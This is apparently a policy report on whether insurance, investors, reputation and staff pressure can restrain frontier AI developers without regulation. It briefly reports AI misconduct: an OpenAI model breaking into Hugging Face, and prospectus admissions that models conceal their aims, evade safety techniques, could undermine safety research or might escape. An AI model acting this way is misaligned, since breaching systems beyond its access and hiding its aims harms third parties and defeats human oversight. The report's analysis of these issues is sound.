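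| Testudo | Cover for lawsuits over AI that a business buys from others | Excludes AI developers and firms that customize models |
| AIUC | Cover for AI agents that pass its safety standard | $50 million per client |
| AXA XL | An addition to cyber insurance for firms that run their own generative models | Excludes users of services such as ChatGPT |

AIUC comes closest to acting as a regulator. It requires clients, such as the AI voice company ElevenLabs, to obtain a certificate under its own safety standard, and outside testers check them every quarter. By contrast, Testudo promised cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits" at its launch, according to Big “I”. This may attract customers, but an insurer that does not inspect a business will struggle to reward it for being careful.

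Munich Re's approach shows how insurance can produce a measurable proxy for risk. The insurer and client agree on an accuracy target, and the premium can reflect how likely the AI system is to miss it. This suits a system that screens mortgage applications, but it would be little help in judging whether a general-purpose model could help someone design a weapon.

### Cover for frontier developers

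Developers can buy much less insurance than they might need. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. CSIS contrasts this with the billions of dollars of cover that one large company can buy for familiar risks such as property damage. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported cover. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

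The main obstacle is that AI losses could all occur at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 100 businesses claim each year, and the total is very unlikely to exceed $150 million. But if all 10,000 rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average yearly loss is $100 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve to survive the second.

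Insurers also know too little about the models. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies and tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. CSIS reports that it failed three outright, including the requirements that the largest possible loss be limited and that the insurer be able to learn what the client knows. Developers can make this worse by restricting access to dangerous models. Pocock, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher, notes that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model kept it from people insurers rely on to evaluate AI. Anthropic had a good safety reason for the restriction, since Mythos was unusually capable at finding and exploiting software flaws.

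Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of 26 October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

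Companies tend to list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly because investors who were warned have a weaker case if they later sue, so the warning is not a forecast of a catastrophe. But it is consistent with the other evidence that developers can buy little insurance.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can help a developer set money aside and may pass some of the risk to other insurers. If the captive keeps all the risk, though, the developer still pays for its own losses, and no outsider has a financial reason to check its safeguards.

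### What happened in cyber insurance

Insurers often expect AI cover to develop the way cyber insurance did. They first excluded computer-related losses from ordinary policies, then sold separate cover for them, which grew into a large business over roughly 20 years.

It is much less clear that cyber insurance made anyone more secure. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarizes, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University argued that it mostly did not. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the criminals attacking their clients.

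According to EconoFact, the job was hard because insurers had little reliable data on past losses, and because judging a client's security can require deep expertise and intrusive access to its systems. Both problems are at least as bad for frontier AI. Developers have strong reasons not to let insurers inspect unreleased models, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base a price on.

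CSIS credits cyber insurers with spreading a basic security checklist, but it accepts much of this criticism. It blames the lack of independent checks, shared data and common standards for these failings, and argues that AI insurance could do better if those were in place early. This is plausible, but it means insurance would need a lot of outside help before it could act as a regulator. CSIS also cites two more optimistic insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market will develop. They may be right that cover will become available, but cyber insurance also became widely available and still drew this criticism.

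### The nuclear comparison

Trout examines how insurers have handled catastrophic risks from nuclear power, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. Nuclear insurance fits his conditions for success much better than cyber insurance does. A nuclear insurer deals with a few reactor operators instead of thousands of varied businesses, so it can get to know each one well and specialize in a single kind of disaster.

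The American arrangement began with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. It has three layers:

- Each operator buys private insurance for the first part of the loss.
- If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund.
- The federal government stands behind both.

The July report by AIUC and its partners sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, private insurers would pay $500 million after a $5 billion accident and the fund would pay the other $4.5 billion. After a $100 billion accident, the two layers would pay $20.5 billion, leaving the government, and therefore taxpayers, to cover the remaining $79.5 billion.

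Trout wants one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its clients, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes. With no competitors, the insurer would not have to cut prices or drop safety conditions to keep clients. Developers that owned a mutual would also pay for one another's accidents, so they would have the same reason to watch their rivals as under Friedman's shared liability.

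Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to arise by itself. One reason, as the startup example shows, is that a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe saves money by going without cover. He therefore recommends a law that makes catastrophe insurance compulsory and stops developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive. He warns against a broad mandate with shallow cover, which could produce many policies for routine accidents without covering the largest risks.

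The nuclear case is encouraging, but it cannot show that insurers would regulate frontier AI without a law. Congress created the arrangement and a federal regulator supervises the reactors, so it is hard to separate the insurers' influence from the regulator's. CSIS adds that a reactor accident happens in one known place, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A similar arrangement for AI would need clear rules on which losses count as one disaster and who decides.

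Setting the premium would also be difficult. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the government write detailed scenarios of AI disasters and ask insurers to estimate the damage, as it already does for terrorism. This could give a useful estimate of a particular disaster's cost but not its likelihood, and the premium depends on both.

### What CSIS proposes

CSIS makes four proposals, which it presents as a way to speed up the use of AI as well as to reduce harm:

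- NIST should run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report most incidents anonymously, with some legal protection, as pilots do with near misses. Severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would require a report by law.
- State insurance regulators should work with federal agencies to recommend how broad AI exclusions may be, map the gaps in cover, and make insurers say whether each policy covers AI.
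- Congress should prepare a layered scheme for catastrophic losses, modelled on the nuclear one, but hold it back until there is enough data to design it.
- Governments should license independent organizations to verify AI systems against published standards.

The database has the strongest support. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers make good regulators, but they too want governments to require standardized data on AI incidents. Insurers cannot price a risk sensibly without knowing how often incidents happen, and the data would help developers and researchers even if no insurance market formed. The database would help least with catastrophes, which are too rare to produce much data.

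The proposal on exclusions would mainly help businesses that use AI. It would prevent them from discovering only after an accident that their policy did not cover it, but it would not require insurers to offer cover.

The idea of licensed verifiers comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS study. The value of verification depends on what a company gains by passing. Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot, due to begin in July 2027, under which courts can take verification into account. An Ohio bill would go much further and presume that a verified company is not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier checked. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or concealed a serious risk. Proof of ordinary carelessness would not be enough, so weak verification could leave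 the public less protected than it is under negligence law today.

### What a refusal to insure tells the public

CSIS calls insurance the most important regulator of AI use in the United States, because many businesses will not do what they cannot insure. In oil shipping, for example, nearly all major terminals require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its allies cut off insurance for Iranian oil in 2012, most of the world's tankers could no longer transport that oil.

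Frontier developers can release a model without proof of insurance. OpenAI has continued to release models although its reported cover is small compared with the claims against it. Insurance exclusions could slow developers indirectly if they led businesses to buy less AI or demand better guarantees. But there are only a few frontier suppliers, and CSIS reports that even large customers often accept terms from them that they would refuse from other vendors.

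An insurer's refusal to cover AI risk suggests that it cannot price the risk reliably or fears too many claims at once. But a standard exclusion gives no information about a particular model. It applies equally to a developer that tested for months and one that skipped testing, so neither can regain cover by being more careful. An insurer that inspected a developer, refused to cover it and published its reasons would provide much better evidence.

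The refusal also imposes no safeguard. An insurer can give a client a reason to isolate dangerous tests from the internet by making isolation a condition of cover, but an insurer that refuses cover has no conditions to enforce and no reason to check on the client the next year.

Going uninsured at least removes moral hazard for a rich developer, because it has to pay for its own accidents as far as it can. But an exclusion in the insurance policy of a small business that uses the developer's model may leave an injured customer who wins in court with no money to collect.

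## Investors and shareholders

Insurers can decline to cover frontier AI, but developers need investors, who supply much of the money for computing power. Investors can influence developers in four ways: they can use the information that securities law entitles them to, vote, sell their shares or refuse to provide new money, and sue over misleading statements.

| Lever | How it could make a developer safer | What that would take |
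|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders learn about a danger early | Specific facts, and readers with the power to act on them |
| Votes | Shareholders replace directors or demand better oversight | A majority of the votes, and owners who care about harm to other people |
| Selling or refusing to fund | Careless developers pay more for capital | A developer that needs new money, and no other investors ready to supply it |
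| Lawsuits | Misleading people about safety becomes expensive | A false or misleading statement, and a loss to investors when the truth comes out |

The best case for judging these levers is Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, its first sale of shares to the general public.

### A warning and a record sale

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible buyers of its shares, on 26 October. The prospectus has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks to investors, compared with 38 such pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It includes a warning that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

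Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO, passing the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The banks running the sale then bought extra shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the $83 offer price, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

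The share price doesn't show that investors read the warning and judged the risk small, because a shareholder can lose only what the shares cost. For example, an investor might see a 10% chance that a catastrophe makes the shares worthless and a 90% chance that they will be worth $130 in two years. The shares would then be worth $117 on average, so they would look like a good buy at $83. The investor would make the same calculation whether the catastrophe did $1 trillion or $10 trillion of harm to strangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who accepted his estimate could still have bought the shares.

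The risk of human extinction hardly affects the price of Anthropic's shares. Extinction would make government bonds and savings accounts just as worthless, so an investor choosing among these assets can ignore the risk.

An investor who expects extinction also cannot profit from being right. The usual way to bet against a company is to borrow its shares, sell them and buy them back later at a lower price. The investor loses a lot of money if the shares double first, and if humanity dies out, nobody is left to collect the winnings. The bet can pay off if other people become frightened before then, or if a smaller accident damages the company. The share price may therefore contain information about lawsuits, new laws and accidents that the company's customers and shareholders would survive, but almost none about the worst risks.

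### Who controls Anthropic

The public bought one of five classes of shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders personally | 49.9% on general matters, shared among all holders |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose |
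| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |

Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The one exception is when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, in which case its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders can give away nearly all their other shares without losing control. Their control ends only if their joint company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

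Under this arrangement, outside shareholders cannot vote to make Anthropic admit more auditors, but they also could not have voted down the delay to its next model that Amodei announced after the flotation. The directors also have legal latitude to make such decisions because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with the long-term benefit of humanity.

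How Anthropic uses that room depends on the founders and the trustees. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are better placed than ordinary directors to turn down a profitable but dangerous release. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That description fits the four trustees, who are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is empty. Trustees who are not AI researchers can still order an outside review, but they have to know when one is needed.

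In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's duty to benefit humanity might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Any discount was too small to prevent a record sale. Investors do not seem to insist on votes either. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

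OpenAI also keeps control away from ordinary shareholders. It became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the directors. The foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares, so, unlike Anthropic's trust, it has a financial interest in the company's growth.

### What happens when shareholders vote on AI

Alphabet and Meta have been public for many years, so they have a record of shareholder votes. The founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, although they own less than a fifth of either company by value, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Other shareholders can put proposals on the ballot at the annual meeting, usually asking the board to publish a report or change a policy.

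Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals in June 2026, and all ten failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) gives the official results and estimates how the vote would have gone without the special shares, which carry ten votes each and are mostly held by the founders.

| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
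| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The estimates assume that every ten-vote share opposed every proposal. If some of those shares did not vote, support among outsiders was lower than the table shows.

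None of the AI proposals was about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The proposal on board oversight came closest to these topics, and it would have failed even without the founders' votes. Only about one in nine outside shareholders voted for the audit committee to oversee AI. Outside shareholders are willing to oppose the board, since they voted almost unanimously for equal voting rights. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to overrule a board without evidence of a clear problem, and that some may have worried about overloading the audit committee. Alphabet had also created a separate risk committee in October 2025, so a shareholder could want better oversight and still vote against assigning it to the audit committee.

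Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 27.9% in 2026, according to figures in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). The comparison exaggerates investors' indifference to AI, since founders control the votes at Alphabet and Meta. But even the highest result for any of these AI proposals in 2026 was only 18.4%, at Amazon, where the founder does not control the vote. That proposal was about whether data centres would stop Amazon from meeting its climate goals.

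Proposals may also become harder to file. For the 2026 season, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon objected to seven proposals that season, and none went to a vote. A year earlier, when the SEC still reviewed its objections, four of the twelve proposals it tried to exclude reached the ballot. The SEC has since proposed repealing Rule 14a-8, which gives shareholders access to the ballot (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*).

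### Investors who own a little of everything

There is a good argument that large investors should care about AI risk even if a developer's founders do not. A big pension fund owns shares in thousands of companies. If one of them makes money by endangering the rest, the fund can lose more on the others than it gains on that company.

The developer in the earlier example is worth $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It could halve that chance for $200 million a year. This would save the developer only $50 million a year on average, because it can lose no more than it is worth, so an investor who owned nothing else would oppose the precaution. Suppose a pension fund owns 2% of every listed company, and $600 billion of the harm would fall on those companies. The precaution would cost the fund $4 million a year but save it $6 million a year on average,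 so the fund should want the developer to pay for it.

This works only for harm that lowers the value of listed companies. If those companies bore less than $400 billion of the harm, the fund would lose money on the precaution, even though society would still save $500 million a year. Deaths and illness among people who own no shares barely affect a portfolio. A fund that owns shares across the whole market also gains if AI raises profits across the economy, so it has a reason to want faster as well as safer development. It would also pay the full cost of investigating a developer, while every other investor shared the benefit.

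Some diversified investors act on this kind of concern. In June 2026 a coalition managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, and the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed the effort (Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). At the annual meeting the next day, a proposal for a report on how Alphabet handles data from users and cloud customers received 6% of the votes, or an estimated 18.5% excluding shares that carry ten votes each. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet disclosed, had 2.5% of the votes.

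Other campaigns are about profit. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society, but in its latest proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the group asks how much revenue AI has earned and how much it must earn to justify the spending. A board that took these questions seriously might spend more carefully or release products sooner.

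So far there is little evidence that diversified owners will restrain AI developers. They have a motive to prevent some kinds of harm, but according to the estimates above, none of the AI proposals at Alphabet in 2026 would have passed even without the ten-vote shares.

### The need for revenue

Selling shares puts limited pressure on an AI developer, because the shares pass to another investor and no money leaves the company. A falling share price hurts the developer later if it wants to sell new shares or pay its staff with them. Refusing to fund a developer in the first place hurts it more, but only if other investors refuse too.

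Anthropic now has less need to please investors. It already held $131 billion in October. It raised $91.6 billion before costs in its flotation, and another $26 billion by selling non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. These seven companies could have made their money conditional on safety, but they make or supply the chips and computing power that AI developers buy, so refusing to fund a customer's growth would reduce their own sales. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud alone.

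Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which analyses an updated filing of 2 November. Spread evenly over the roughly two decades they cover, the commitments would cost around $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. The company made an operating loss that quarter, mainly because it had rented extra computers at short notice. If it stopped releasing better models for a year and customers moved to rivals, it would still owe the money.

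Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from the October filing. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also concludes that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay it announced a month later shows that it would slow down without the rest of the industry, at least for several weeks. That delay is encouraging, but Anthropic had record funds and no shareholder able to object. A developer short of cash would find it harder to delay.

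### Suing over misleading statements

A developer that misleads investors about safety can be liable to them for large damages. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document was false about something important to investors or left out a fact needed to avoid misleading them. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but for most later statements, investors must show that the company lied deliberately or was reckless.

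Suppose a developer sells a billion shares at $80 each and says in its prospectus that outside experts test every model before release. A newspaper then reveals that nobody outside the company had tested the two latest models, and the price falls to $60. If the revelation caused the whole fall, the buyers could claim $20 billion. California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million per violation. Investors may also have an easier case than the Federal Trade Commission would. It is hard to prove that customers cared about the tests, but a sudden drop in the share price is good evidence that investors did.

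Courts can also treat a warning as misleading if it presents a problem that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet on this basis over a software flaw that had exposed data from its Google+ social network. The company later settled for $350 million.

The threat of a securities fraud suit makes it risky for a developer to lie, but does not require it to be careful, because a company that truthfully discloses poor safeguards has misled nobody. Damages are based on what investors lost when they learned the truth, so people injured by a model get nothing from the suit. Because the company pays, its current shareholders bear much of the cost of compensating earlier buyers.

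Lawsuits can also make companies more guarded. Anthropic has warned that people suing it could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI (Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). It also told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A company worried about lawsuits and backlash has reason to warn of many dangers but give few details about any of them.

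### What the prospectus brought out

Disclosure did better than the other three levers. Anthropic had to reveal who controls it and how much it has promised to spend, and it had no safety policy that would have made it publish either. The risk factors also contained some specific admissions:

- Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or the training of later models.
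- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- AI could progress faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new models.

The most useful addition came in the 2 November filing, where Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic's promises to delay dangerous models depend on this threshold for automated research. Outsiders learned about it 17 days before trading began, and before any accident. Anthropic might have published some of this anyway, since it had already been open about many of the risks. But the prospectus put the information in one document and gave buyers the right to sue if it was wrong.

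This information was disclosed under securities law that applies to any company selling shares to the public, so it would be available without AI regulation, but it is meant for investors. Chakravorti argues that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders and leaves out the risks its products pose to everyone else. Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a separate statement of risks to the public. He has an interest in the idea, because he runs a register of AI harms that could be used to write such a statement, but the gap he describes is real. If a model did $5 billion of damage to strangers and no court was likely to make the company pay, the damage might have little effect on its share price.

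Investors also learned little about how likely these risks are. A company can warn that a model might escape without giving a probability or publishing the test results behind the warning. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

Disclosure also depends on a company's size, because a company has to disclose what is important to its own investors. Anthropic sells little besides AI models, so almost any serious problem with them would be important to its investors. Alphabet had revenue of $403 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising, and a safety problem at Google DeepMind would have to be much larger to be important to Alphabet's investors.

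## Reputation among customers, staff and the public

Reputation disciplines a company when people learn something bad about it and change how they deal with it in ways that hurt the company. This works only if the bad news becomes public, people can trace it to a particular company, and those who learn it can withhold something the company wants. People who live downstream of a factory may know that it is polluting their river, but if it sells only to paint makers abroad, they have no business to take elsewhere.

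### What a bad name costs

Economists often estimate the cost of a damaged reputation from share prices. Suppose a regulator fines a company $20 million, and over the next few days the company's market value falls by $180 million more than market movements explain. The fine accounts for $20 million of that, and the other $160 million is roughly what investors expect the company to lose because people trust it less.

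Armour, Mayer and Polo applied this method to British financial regulators' cases from 2001 to 2011. Britain suited the method well because its regulators announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. In the United States, the news tends to leak out over years. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* reports that the fall in share value was on average nine times the penalty. But the reputational loss occurred only when a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. When the victims did not trade with the firm, the announcement had no effect on its share price.

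American research shows a similar split. Companies caught inflating their accounts have lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. For pollution, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so little of the loss can be attributed to reputation. The paper studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but had documented fines for only 148, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

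*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) got the same result from the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value, so they were not making up for the lack of a reputational penalty.

Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?*, studied accusations that had led to almost no legal penalties, so any fall in share price would reflect reputation alone. They found no effect on share prices.

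Shoppers seem to react more than investors do. Houston, Lin, Shan and Shen matched almost 150 million purchases by American households with more than 1,600 scandals, such as those over pollution, tax evasion and discrimination. The average scandal cut a company's sales by 5–10% for at least six months, according to Chicago Booth's *Scandals Reveal How Much Consumers Really Care about ESG*. *Do Consumers Care About ESG?* (Meier, Servaes and colleagues, 2026) also found, using shop sales data, that bad environmental and social news significantly reduces demand.

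Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose a company worth $15 billion sells $10 billion of goods a year at a 10% profit margin. If its sales fall by 7.5% for six months, it loses $375 million in sales but only $37.5 million in profit, or 0.25% of its value. A loss that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in its share price.

The sales drop may also last longer than six months. Yao's *ESG News, Future Cash Flows, and Firm Value* reports that after bad environmental, social or governance news, analysts cut their forecasts for up to three years ahead, mainly because they expected lower sales, and that sales and earnings then fell. The effect was stronger for companies that sell to consumers. Some of these scandals involved employees or shareholders, though, so the results do not isolate the effect of harm to strangers. Such harm probably reduces a consumer brand's sales somewhat,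 but much less than cheating its customers would.

### Third-party harm from AI

If this pattern holds for AI, reputation would do little to discipline companies for many of the worst harms, because customers who are not hurt themselves have little reason to leave. Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because reputational losses add nothing to the fine in those cases, but in the no-regulation baseline there is no AI regulator to impose them.

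Runaway agents may be an exception. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was an outsider, but the break-in was also worrying for anyone considering giving an OpenAI agent access to their own systems. Customers therefore have a stronger selfish reason to care whether a developer can control its models than whether it can stop criminals from using them.

### Customers

Chatbot users can switch to a competitor in minutes, but the best-documented scandal over harm to third parties did not visibly drive customers away from the developer. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok drew worldwide criticism because people were using it to make sexualized images of women and children without consent. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites figures from the data firm Apptopia showing that Grok's US market share rose from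 14% in December to 17.8% in January. Its share had grown by just over one percentage point a month over the previous eleven months, so its growth sped up during the scandal.

Kantrowitz (2026) reported that Grok's downloads surged just as the news broke, and put its January share of daily US users of chatbot apps at 15.2%. Grok might have grown even faster without the scandal, but the publicity may also have attracted people who wanted to make such images. The women and children in the images were not customers, so they could not respond by cancelling subscriptions.

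A few weeks later many users did turn against OpenAI, though not over a safety failure. On 27 February the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on military use of Claude, and OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the military's classified systems. The next day, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the usual rate, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. One-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the US (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

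The boycott probably did little damage to OpenAI, although conditions for it were close to ideal. The story was public and easy to follow, the two companies had taken opposite sides, and a good substitute was free to download. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calls the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business" and points out that ChatGPT was already losing ground. Ordinary competition moved far more users than the protest did. In the year before the boycott, ChatGPT's share of the US app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Fortune (2026).

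Business customers spend more and have more to lose, but they may find it harder to judge what they are buying. Consumers can see whether a chatbot makes things up, but a bank that puts AI agents into hundreds of processes cannot easily foresee how they might fail. Trout cites commentators who think AI systems are so complex and change so quickly that assessing them fully is extremely difficult. Published ratings such as the Future of Life Institute's safety index may help, although a bank will care most about the risks to itself.

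### Staff who resign

Employees know more than customers do, and a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

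Coxon's departure was probably not a publicity stunt ahead of Anthropic's flotation, although some people suspected it was. He gave up a lot of money to leave. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) adds that no bank preparing a share sale would want such headlines just before it.

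Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also said that the risk from current models was low, a caveat that State of AI found missing from most headlines. Dario Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that he also published a plan to keep building.

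It is hard to shame a company by pointing out a danger it openly admits. Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. He mainly complained about the race between AI companies, which Anthropic also blames. His resignation may have made it easier for Anthropic to justify delaying its next model in November, but there is no evidence that it caused the delay.

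By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports wrote that he called the company's culture "broken" and that OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. OpenAI could cite its September pause as an example of slowing down. Robinson's criticism still deserves weight because outsiders rely on the reports he was responsible for, but they cannot check his judgement without knowing what he saw.

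### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strongest for people whose work makes models more capable. Their departure slows the developer down if it cannot replace them, and even if it can, they have stopped contributing. Leaving may also persuade the public in a way that an internal memo would not, especially if they give up money to do it.

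The case for staying is that resignations can leave a company with fewer people who would object to a reckless release. Suppose a research team of 100 has 30 such people. If ten of them resign and the company hires ten replacements with the same mix of views as the original team, only 23 likely objectors remain, and the next decision is a little easier to get past them. Safety staff also run the dangerous-capability tests and write the risk reports, so outsiders may end up with worse information if the best of them leave.

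Whether it is better to stay or leave depends largely on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so staying would have meant helping to build the systems he feared. Hubinger works on making models safe, and by staying he could say publicly, while still a manager there, that the company had no plan for its hardest problem. That option is valuable only as long as the company tolerates such statements. If a safety researcher's warnings neither change decisions nor reach the public, staying mostly helps the company look responsible.

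### Protection for whistleblowers

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and without AI regulation it may be legal to train a very dangerous model. California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law to the authorities. Federal securities rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone reporting possible fraud to the SEC. An engineer would therefore have some protection for reporting that a prospectus contained lies about safety tests, but very little for reporting that a plan was reckless if the prospectus had described it honestly.

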